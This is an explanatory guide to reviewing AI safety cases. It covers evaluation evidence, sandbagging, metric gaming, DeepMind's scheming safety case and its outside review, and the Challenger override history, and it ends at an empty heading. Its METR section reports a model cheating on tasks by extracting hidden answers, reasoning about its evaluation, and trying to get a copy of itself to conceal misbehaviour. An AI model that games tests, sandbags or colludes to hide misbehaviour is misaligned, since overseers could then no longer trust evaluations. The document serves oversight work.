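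Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what someone measured from the useful conclusion they want to draw. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The count covered only aircraft that had survived, so it showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where there were no holes, although the higher count had seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage. Model M's monitoring logs have the same weakness, since they contain only the misuse that staff detected. A log could be short because misuse is rare or because staff miss most of it.

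### Tests that a dangerous model would also fail

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The developer describes the attacks that matter, chooses smaller exercises to stand in for them, called proxy tasks, and tests the model on these. A common one is capture-the-flag, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The template also lists defeaters, several of which describe ways of making weak evidence look strong.

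Failed tests are weak evidence that a model is incapable if evaluators have done too little elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do with better prompts, software tools and extra training. Without proper elicitation, a capable model will fail many tasks, and so will an incapable one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. At the most demanding standard in the template, evaluators keep improving the set-up until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little gain.

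The reviewer should request the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs, which Goemans and colleagues say should go to independent reviewers. The transcripts will show whether the model failed because it could not do the task or because a tool crashed, time ran out or the model refused. A chart of score against effort is also worth requesting. If Model M's score doubled in the last week of elicitation, the team stopped too early.

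The template also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Later work gives reviewers more reason to ask about it. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They propose using game theory to check the reasoning in safety cases that depend on evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This doesn't show that the model held back on any test, but a developer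 can no longer dismiss sandbagging in a sentence. The reviewer should ask for the model's unedited reasoning, which METR received, and for results after extra training on the tasks, which count as evidence against sandbagging under the template.

The choice of proxy tasks matters as much as the effort put into them, because some tasks make the test easy for the developer to pass. A claim that a model can't do something is easier to support with tasks the model does badly on, and the template warns that commercial pressure could push evaluators towards them. A claim about safeguards is easier to support if the tests use weak attacks.

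A reviewer should ask that outsiders choose, or at least approve, the tasks, and that people of known skill attempt them too. If professional security testers also fail Model M's exercises, the model's failure means little. The reviewer should also ask for at least one exercise that covers a whole attack, because scores on separate pieces may not show what a model can do when it combines them.

### Moving the threshold or the version

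A developer can choose the threshold for a test after seeing the score. Suppose Model M solves 38% of the exercises and the developer then sets the level of concern at 40%. If the model had solved 48%, the developer might have set it at 50%. A developer willing to do this passes whether or not the model is dangerous, so the pass has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The score of 38% is still evidence, but the reviewer has to interpret it without relying on the developer's threshold.

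Goemans and colleagues want thresholds to reflect how well real groups, such as people with no technical training and cybersecurity apprentices, perform without the model. They admit that volunteers in an experiment may be less motivated than real attackers. A developer may therefore have an honest reason to revise a threshold late. The reviewer should request the dated original threshold, the data behind it, and each revision, then compare the score with every version of the threshold.

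The model version can also change between testing and release. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a separate supporting argument that the system tested is the real one, that the measuring equipment is trustworthy and that the testers followed the procedure. For Model M, whose outside testers tested an earlier filter, the reviewer should request exact identifiers for the model and the filter, a list of everything that changed after the test, and a repeat of some attacks, ideally those that nearly worked the first time, on the version that will ship.

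The right version of the model to test depends on the claim. A test of whether a model lacks a capability should use the model without safeguards, and a test of the safeguards should use exactly what customers will get. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called "railfree".

### No successes in 60 attempts

Suppose testers try to get past Model M's filter 60 times and never succeed. The developer writes that the filter withstood every attack, which is true. But if the filter really lets through a share p of attacks, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives

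p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

At 95% confidence, 60 attempts with no successes still allow a true success rate of up to 4.9%, or about 49 successes in 1,000 attempts. The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, 60 attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. The 4.9% is the highest rate the test has not ruled out, not an estimate of the true rate.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 4.9% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

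A stronger claim needs a much larger sample. A developer needs 299 attempts with no successes to rule out a success rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Sixty attempts with no successes hardly help a reviewer choose between those two rates, because that result is only about 1.7 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. If one of the 60 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit on the rate would be 7.7%, which is not dramatically higher than the limit with no successes.

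All this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. The reviewer should therefore ask how many distinct methods were tried, how many people devised them, and what the upper limit on the success rate is. The reviewer should also ask whether the top-level claim would still hold if the true rate were at that limit.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

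GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

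| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, partly because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

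None of this suggests that METR or OpenAI gamed the estimate. METR followed its usual rule and published the alternatives beside it. But a developer could give readers very different impressions of the same runs by publishing only "11.3 hours" or only "over 270 hours".

Which scoring rule favours the developer depends on the claim. A developer arguing that a model is not very capable will prefer to count cheating as failure. There is a good argument for this in a programming task, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can write the program. But if Model M broke into the scoring system of a cyber test to read the hidden string, it would have failed the exercise as set while demonstrating the kind of skill the developer says it lacks. The reviewer should request the scoring rule as it stood before the test, the results under each reasonable alternative and the transcripts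 of the disputed runs. If the claim holds under every reasonable rule, the choice of rule doesn't matter much.

### A better score with the same harm

Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that a platform that knows the metric used to audit it can sometimes game that metric. They study platforms that recommend content to users, which British and European regulators increasingly want to measure. An auditor announces a detector that scores each item for harmfulness, and the platform passes if the average score of what it shows stays under a limit. The platform can often show the same harmful item in several forms, for instance with different captions. If two forms get different scores, the platform can lower its average by switching to the lower-scoring one, without reducing the harm users see.

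In one worked example, a harmful item scored 0.85 in its original form and 0.10 in a disguised one. With the limit at 0.10, a platform that chose the most profitable mix passed the audit while showing only harmful material.

The proposed repair groups the equivalent forms and gives every form the highest score in its group. With the repair, the platform could show no harmful material at the same limit. At a looser limit of 0.20, harmful material made up 7.4% of what the platform showed with the repair and 100% without it. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, also at a limit of 0.20, the averages were 11.6% and 100%.

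The repair also guarantees an upper limit on the harmful share of what the platform shows. Each harmful group has a highest score, and α is the lowest of these. If the groups are correct, the harmful share can't exceed the platform's average repaired score divided by α. In the worked example α was 0.85, so a platform that passed at 0.20 could show at most 23.5% harmful material. If the detector misses every form of some harmful item, α is low and the limit becomes too high to be useful. With α at 0.05, the same platform's limit would be 400%.

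The data are invented, and the proof covers only the forms the auditor has listed. A platform could still create a new disguise or lobby over the groupings. But the idea carries over to Model M fairly easily. Suppose testers try 20 attacks in 10 wordings each, and the filter blocks 190 of the 200 requests, or 95%. If the ten that get through belong to ten different attacks, half the attacks have a wording that works. The developer could add 100 more wordings that the filter already blocks and report 96.7% without making anyone safer. A reviewer should therefore ask for results grouped by attack, with each attack scored by its most successful wording, because an attacker needs only one that works.

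### Passing without being safe

Volkswagen installed software on certain diesel models that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the US Justice Department.

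A clean car and a car with this software would both pass the laboratory test, so even a thousand repetitions could not have distinguished them. Suspicion came from a different kind of evidence, measurements on the road. In 2014 a West Virginia University study found that the cars' road emissions did not match their laboratory results, and regulators began asking more detailed questions (The Truth About Cars, *Indictment*, 2016).

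Bloomfield and Rushby give a general reason for this. Once a reviewer has one piece of evidence, the best second piece is one that would be surprising, given the first, if the claim were false. After a car with Volkswagen's software had passed one laboratory test, a second pass would have been no surprise, but a clean reading on the road would have been very surprising. The equivalent for Model M is to test it through ordinary customer accounts, with attacks the developer has not seen, and compare the results with those in the file.

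An AI model might come to behave differently during testing even if nobody at the developer intended it to. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught the misbehaviour. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if a model that hides its bad behaviour would also pass.

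Tests can also be uninformative when everyone is honest. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They look for a specific activity that people believed would provide new information about safety, but that did not change what the organisation believed. The fault lies in how particular people carried out the activity on a particular occasion, so using a respected method does not prevent it. They note that before the Challenger disaster, NASA put great effort into identifying safety issues but was very reluctant to believe there were real problems.

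Rae and Alexander observe that regulators typically assume an activity that can demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. A reviewer can check that assumption by asking Model M's developer which test result would have stopped the release, and whether this kind of test has ever delayed or changed a release. The developer may have a good answer to the first question even if no model has ever failed the test, since all its models may have been safe. If nobody can describe a result that would have changed the decision, the test did not inform it.

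### Confidence scores

After weighing each piece of evidence, a reviewer may want to combine them into a single figure, such as 90% confidence that Model M is safe enough. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined twelve methods for doing this. They altered the inventors' own examples to look for implausible results, and found some for nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

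One method of scoring whether a safety argument is sufficient can let good evidence about some hazards hide bad evidence about another. For a system with 21 hazards, the score was 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with almost worthless evidence, the score fell only to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. A developer could exploit this by splitting its well-controlled hazards into many small ones.

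Another method started with 85% confidence that the hazard analysis was complete. When Graydon and Holloway replaced that figure with 99.9% and then 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone with almost no trust in the list of hazards would therefore still have been fairly sure that the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods failed because they tried to judge the logic of an argument and the strength of its evidence in one calculation. They would check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. They offer two formulas for this and expect a good estimate to fall between the two results. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four claims about Model M, and 90% confident that those four are enough to establish the top-level claim. One formula multiplies the five figures and gives 59% confidence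 in the top-level claim. The more cautious formula adds up the five 10% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives 50%. The example shows how quickly small doubts accumulate, but both results still depend on five guesses. When they wrote, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on the NASA counterexamples.

Likelihood ratios also depend on guesses, but a reviewer can use the estimate for one trial to ask a question that the developer can answer, such as why a three-week trial would not have found more. A single score for the whole case makes it easier to overlook one bad result. Graydon and Holloway say that accepted safety practice is to investigate the cause of any undesired result before deciding to overlook it. If Model M's file contains such a result, the reviewer should ask for that investigation however high the overall score.

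## Testing an argument that is well formed but misleading

A developer can choose demanding tests, report every one, and still draw a conclusion that the tests don't support. A reviewer who checks only the evidence will miss this, because the fault is in the argument.

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if its premises are also true. "Everything our staff have checked is safe; our staff have checked Model M; therefore Model M is safe" is valid, but its first premise may be false if staff checks miss things, and a reader can't tell that from the wording. A safety case drawn as a diagram has the same weakness. A reviewer or software can confirm that every claim rests on smaller claims and every branch ends in evidence without learning whether the smaller claims are true or enough to support the larger ones.

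### Where a tidy argument goes wrong

The simplest way to mislead is to make a claim broader than the evidence supports. For example, a developer might test a filter only in English and conclude that "the filter blocks harmful requests". A paragraph on page 40 may mention that the tests were in English, but people will remember the broader claim.

Undefined terms can also mislead. Nobody can disprove the claim that a model gives no "material" help until someone says how much help is material. Two readers can accept the claim while understanding it differently, and the developer can choose a definition later, once it knows what it needs to defend.

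Sometimes a step is missing between the evidence and the claim. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, gives the example of a company that argues its programmers are competent because they have all completed a training course, and attaches their genuine training records. But the course may have been two years ago, focused on the wrong programming language, and been taught by someone presenting the material for the first time. The records prove that the programmers attended, but the company hasn't explained why attending would make them competent.

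An argument that the developer has dealt with every hazard on a list can mislead if the list is incomplete. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The claim fails if the drone meets unexpected turbulence higher up. If the developer never thought of turbulence, everything supporting the claim could be correct and the drone could still crash.

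Finally, a developer can list a doubt and never answer it. For example, they might admit in the limitations section that the tests may not resemble real attacks, but leave the conclusion unchanged. This looks candid, and readers may assume that someone who noticed the problem also dealt with it.

Engineers have been cataloguing such errors since at least 2006, when Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Gohar and colleagues use it and a newer taxonomy of their own to sort doubts into types such as logical, evidence-based and contextual. Naming an error helps a reviewer explain an objection, but it doesn't show whether the developer meant to mislead.

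### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind first argues that a misaligned model (one with the wrong goals) could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

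This argument is valid, and it makes the developer's task much easier because the developer only has to show that the model lacks either stealth or awareness. Suppose the tests justified 90% confidence that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% confidence that it lacks awareness. The developer could then be 99% confident that it lacks at least one, but only 81% confident that it lacks both. The advantage disappears if the first half of the argument is wrong. If a model could cause severe harm with awareness alone, proving that it lacks stealth would not rule out that harm.

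*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of the argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

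The team used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Authors using it justify each step of the argument and each piece of evidence, aiming to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield was applying his own method, and the review didn't compare it with any other.

Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then examined what the case covered and checked its logic. Next, it drew a model of the system and worked out for itself how severe harm could occur. After that, it weighed the evidence, searched for counterexamples and wrote counter-cases.

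The team praised much of what it read. DeepMind had made a clear claim about what the model could not do, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model had the right goals. The tests were thoughtful, and DeepMind had released them for others to use. It had also been unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of its weak points.

#### What the case covered

The top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram was that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly discussed a narrower risk, severe harm through scheming, and the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The team understood the broad wording in the diagram to be deliberate. DeepMind apparently assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

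DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case was for "internal deployment", but DeepMind had not explained whether that meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The team also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

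The team's diagram of the system had 11 parts, including the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one part, the language model. But the other parts can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model with no information about the company's network may get a great deal of it if an employee pastes the documentation into its instructions.

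#### Counterexamples and unanswered doubts

The first half of DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The team offered two main counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, staff could make a disastrous change without hiding anything, and the ordinary checks did not stop it.

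Knight Capital's loss is below the team's own billion-dollar threshold, so only the CrowdStrike incident meets it. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. That reply would not defend the top-level claim, which covers harm of every kind. It would only partly defend the narrower claim, because a saboteur could have submitted the same faulty update and passed the same checks.

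The team also checked the evidence for two claims and found that both had less support than a reader would assume from DeepMind's labels. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the oversight claim, but the team found only a short paragraph comparing models with human employees, with no formal threat model or worked examples. For the claim that a model needs situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus and two works. DeepMind did not mention that one of these works also describes failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting loopholes in its reward.

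Two members then went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch before criticising the other's work. The team listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. These included the possibilities that a model acts too fast for human overseers, that commercial pressure weakens oversight, and that the model underperformed on purpose. DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

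Two of the other ten are objections to the either-or structure. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax oversight, and a model with stealth but no awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. The team recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities. Even that would not support the broad claim, because some accidents the team described require neither ability. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves the agent's change, and Google Cloud fails for customers such as hospitals and airlines.

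#### What the counter-cases established

Strictly, a countercase is an argument that the safety case's top-level claim is false, written in the same form as the safety case. In its three countercases, the team argued more modestly that DeepMind had not justified relying on its tests, on human oversight, or on evidence about the model without evidence about the company. On the last point, the team wanted to know how DeepMind controls changes to its models and who has the authority to stop a deployment. None of the three is an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

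This weaker form is easier to write, and some of its objections would defeat almost any developer's safety case. For example, the team observed that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. A regulator that accepted this objection would have to reject every AI safety case that relies mainly on such tests, so it cannot use the objection to tell a misleading case from an honest one. Other objections are specific to DeepMind's file. Nine of its eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file, so the tests were much less varied than a reader would expect from their number.

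The team did not accuse DeepMind of gaming the safety case. It wrote that the gaps reflected the current state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. It also judged the case by the standard appropriate for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research.

A small team can evidently find serious problems in a case like this. Some members had never worked on a safety case before, and many of the concerns the team later developed had already come up when members first read the case alone. Formally weighing the evidence helped members think, but they did not find the results directly useful.

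Time is a bigger obstacle, because DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. A three-month review would use up most of that period, and this review appeared in April 2026, about a year after the case. The reviewers noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing the detailed work.

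### Working through a misleading argument

A reviewer with less time can follow a shorter version of the same method, which is to define what the claim covers, diagram the system, list hazards independently, look for defeaters for each step of the argument, and then build a countercase. Here is an argument that Model M's developer might submit.

> Model M, with its safeguards, gives novices no material help with serious cyberattacks. We identified three ways in which a novice might use it: writing malicious code, finding weaknesses in a target, and writing fraudulent emails. In trials on our chat service, novices with Model M completed no more of these tasks than novices with a search engine. Users might try to disguise an attack by splitting it into innocent-looking requests. Our monitoring team knows about this technique and watches for it.

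Assume that everything after the first sentence is true. The developer has still planted four flaws.

To pin down the scope of the top-level claim, the reviewer rewrites it in plain words and asks what result would make it false. In this case the reviewer can't tell, because the developer has not defined "material". The trial counted completed tasks, so a model that only halved the time novices took would count as no help. The developer needs to say how much help, including time saved, would be material, and justify that threshold without relying on its own results.

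One test is to draw the system, including every way a customer can reach the model and everything the model can act on. While drawing it, the reviewer finds from the developer's price list that business customers get a version of Model M that can run commands on a computer. The trials used only the chat service, so the claim covers more than they tested. The developer must either narrow the claim or test the other version.

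**Listing the hazards independently.** Before studying the developer's three hazards, the reviewer follows an attack from start to finish: getting into a network, spreading to other machines, stealing or destroying data, and avoiding detection. All three of the developer's hazards concern preparing the attack or getting in, but a novice who has bought a stolen password can skip that stage and ask Model M what to do next. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list will easily think of more ways to get in, but may never notice that the list omits the later stages. The DeepMind reviewers recommend doing this analysis independently for much the same reason.

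Reviewers can test each step of the argument by raising doubts about it. Hobbs distinguishes three kinds: a rebutting doubt is that the claim is wrong, an undermining doubt is that the evidence is wrong, and an undercutting doubt is that both may be right but the evidence doesn't establish the claim. An undercutting doubt exposes the flaw in the developer's final sentence. The monitoring team does know about split requests, but that would be just as true if it had never caught one. The developer raised the right doubt but didn't answer it. To do so, the developer would need to report how many split attacks testers attempted and how many the staff caught.

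**Build the countercase.** Its top-level claim is that Model M, as released, gives novices material help with serious cyberattacks. Three smaller claims support it:

- A novice can start inside a network by buying a stolen password.
- The business version can then choose and run commands that the novice doesn't understand.
- The novice can split the work into requests that neither the filter nor the staff will stop.

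Nothing in the developer's argument contradicts these claims. The reviewer can now specify a trial that would test them together, though they remain unproven. One group of volunteers would get the business version, a password to a simulated network and permission to split their requests. Testers would compare their progress with that of a second group who had only a search engine. If Model M made no material difference, the countercase would fail and the developer would have a much better safety case than the one it submitted.

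The countercase is worth writing even after the reviewer has found all four flaws. A developer can answer separate objections with small amendments, such as a definition or a footnote, but such amendments are less likely to answer a single account of how an attack would succeed.

### Asking how the system could be unsafe

Ideally, the developer's own engineers would find these flaws first, but the format they write in may discourage this. Hobbs ran an experiment to test whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. He later cited it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, the common diagram format, leads to confirmation bias, for much the same reason that Leveson gave. This is only one experiment, and it would be a mistake to blame the diagrams alone.

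Hobbs also reported that his company, BlackBerry QNX, had prepared safety cases for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and that each had satisfied the outside auditors. For its 2018 certification, QNX kept the diagrams but encouraged engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and then tried to eliminate each of their arguments. This uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX could not fix some of them immediately, and sent the certification body thirteen formal requests that set out its plans to fix them.

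One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated check whenever they submit code for review. When QNX had asked whether people followed the rule, the programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. When it asked whether anyone could think of a time the rule wasn't followed, some programmers said that people did not always publish new results after revising their code. They had worried about this for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report.

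This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Another close review of the same product, by any method, might have found some of the problems. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, although they did not. QNX's experience fits the premise of *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that substantial improvement doesn't require additional notations or tools. QNX used its existing diagrams for a new purpose, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the questions.

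The method also depends on the company wanting to hear the answers. Hobbs remarks that it may not suit someone trying to push an inadequate product through certification. An outside reviewer can get some of the benefit by asking staff the reversed question directly. Asking "When did you last depart from the test procedure for Model M?" is more likely to produce a useful answer than asking "Did you follow the test procedure?", which encourages people to say yes. An employee who wants to conceal something then has to lie.

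### Defeater Cards and easy doubts

Developers often record doubts about a safety case, called defeaters, so briefly that nobody can check the answers to them. Gohar and colleagues found defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card for each defeater that records which part of the case is in doubt, why the doubt matters, what expertise the people who raised it have, when and where it applies, what the developer has done about it, and what risk remains. They derived 16 criteria for the card from 46 papers and their own experience.

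Their drone example shows how this can help. The doubt is that the drone's sensors may disagree when something partly blocks the view or clutters the radar, so that the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The response on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which should help with glare but does nothing obvious about radar clutter. A reviewer can notice the mismatch because the doubt and the response are on the same card. The card also shows that the fix is not available on every aircraft and that the doubt is still open.

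Gohar and colleagues have written cards for several kinds of system but have not yet studied how other people use them, so it is unclear whether the cards help reviewers catch more problems.

The cards don't stop a developer from choosing convenient doubts. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking", which includes leaving defeaters out, misclassifying them, or selecting them to make a case look robust. Model M's developer could fill in thirty cards about minor matters, answer every one convincingly, and never mention the business version. DeepMind listed ten difficult doubts and resolved none of them to the reviewers' satisfaction, yet its list is far more useful to a reader than those thirty cards would be. The share of doubts a developer has answered is therefore a poor measure of a safety case, and a regulator that rewarded a high share would encourage developers to list easy ones.

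A better check is for reviewers to list their own serious doubts first, then see how many the developer raised. If the developer covered the minor doubts thoroughly but missed all the serious ones, its good answers should not reassure anyone. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal standards for completeness, automated searches of logs and past failures, and assessment by third parties. Searching past failures looks especially useful against gaming, because a developer will find it harder to dismiss a doubt as far-fetched when the problem has already happened.

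### Safety cases that nobody understands

A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its developers understood their system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Language models weaken that inference. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who include two of the DeepMind reviewers, warn that AI-generated documents can appear coherent without supporting genuine human understanding, while pressure to move quickly reduces scrutiny.

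Language models make a misleading argument easier to produce and harder to blame on anyone. A developer can ask a model for a fluent reply to every defeater on a reviewer's list. If one of the replies contains a false step, the person who submitted it may not have known. In that case nobody planned the deception, but someone still chose to sign an argument without understanding it.

Barrett and colleagues propose two additional documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the account of the decision and the system is good enough to act on. It must show that the argument is coherent and based on facts, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. It must also explain any conflict with what outsiders know.

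The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. They have to support this by showing that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They must do the same for the system, the decision and how they framed it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

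The researchers worked through the idea for a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent. They also applied it to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to see how it worked under much greater uncertainty. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but had not yet tried them, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who has only been well briefed.

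A written statement would prove little on its own, because a language model can draft one as easily as a safety case. The reviewer can learn more from a conversation, particularly by asking what would happen if the facts were different. For example, the reviewer might ask the executive who approved Model M what would follow if the monitoring staff caught only half as much misuse as estimated in the file. Someone who understands the argument can work out which claims would fail and whether the top-level claim would survive. For a very complex system, no single person may be able to answer everything, and the executive can reasonably rely on a specialist. But the executive should know which specialist to ask, and the specialist should be able to answer without consulting the safety case.

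## Reading the record of overrides and objections

A safety case sets out why a system is safe, so it has no natural place for internal objections or failed tests that someone overrode. These belong in an override record. When someone proceeds despite a failed test, an unmet condition or an objection, they make an entry stating who decided, when and why. Reviewers can read this record alongside the safety case to see which internal warnings managers set aside.

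### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate the accident, found several inches of paper from the flight's readiness reviews, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem. It relied heavily on testimony to work out how NASA had decided to launch.

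The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and muted the line for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

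Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed it. He and another NASA manager remembered that a colleague asked whether anyone on the call disagreed and that nobody spoke up. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly writes that he was too upset to remember the question. Nobody told the senior officials responsible for the launch that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission concluded that if those officials had known all the facts, they would very probably not have launched.

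Lawrence Mulloy, who managed Challenger's boosters for NASA, testified that he had not told senior launch officials about the engineers' concern over the cold. He said no launch rule covered the temperature of the booster joint, so nobody needed a waiver. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site had argued with him the night before the launch about what temperatures the boosters were qualified for. Even if Mulloy was right, an override record that staff fill in only when they break a rule would not have included this objection. A serious objection should require an entry whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

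The managers also reversed the burden of proof. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, although the flight history contained figures that did. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had suffered heat damage to the seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. The managers had compared only the damaged flights, which hid the link with temperature. An override record should therefore require the person who goes ahead to justify the decision, rather than leaving the objector to prove that disaster will follow.

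NASA did have a formal record of the O-ring problem. In July 1985, after a seal failed on one flight and its backup began to erode, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem or explain why it was safe to fly with it. According to the Rogers Commission, he then waived the constraint himself for every later flight, including Challenger's. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to the next level of management, but the officials there apparently did not know it existed.

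Five days before the launch, staff marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Mulloy and a colleague testified that this was an error. Thiokol had asked for the closure in December while it was still looking for a fix, and the engineer who drafted the request told the commission he wrote it "because I was asked to do it." With the problem marked closed, the staff who cross-checked open problems did not raise it at the final review.

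### What an entry should contain

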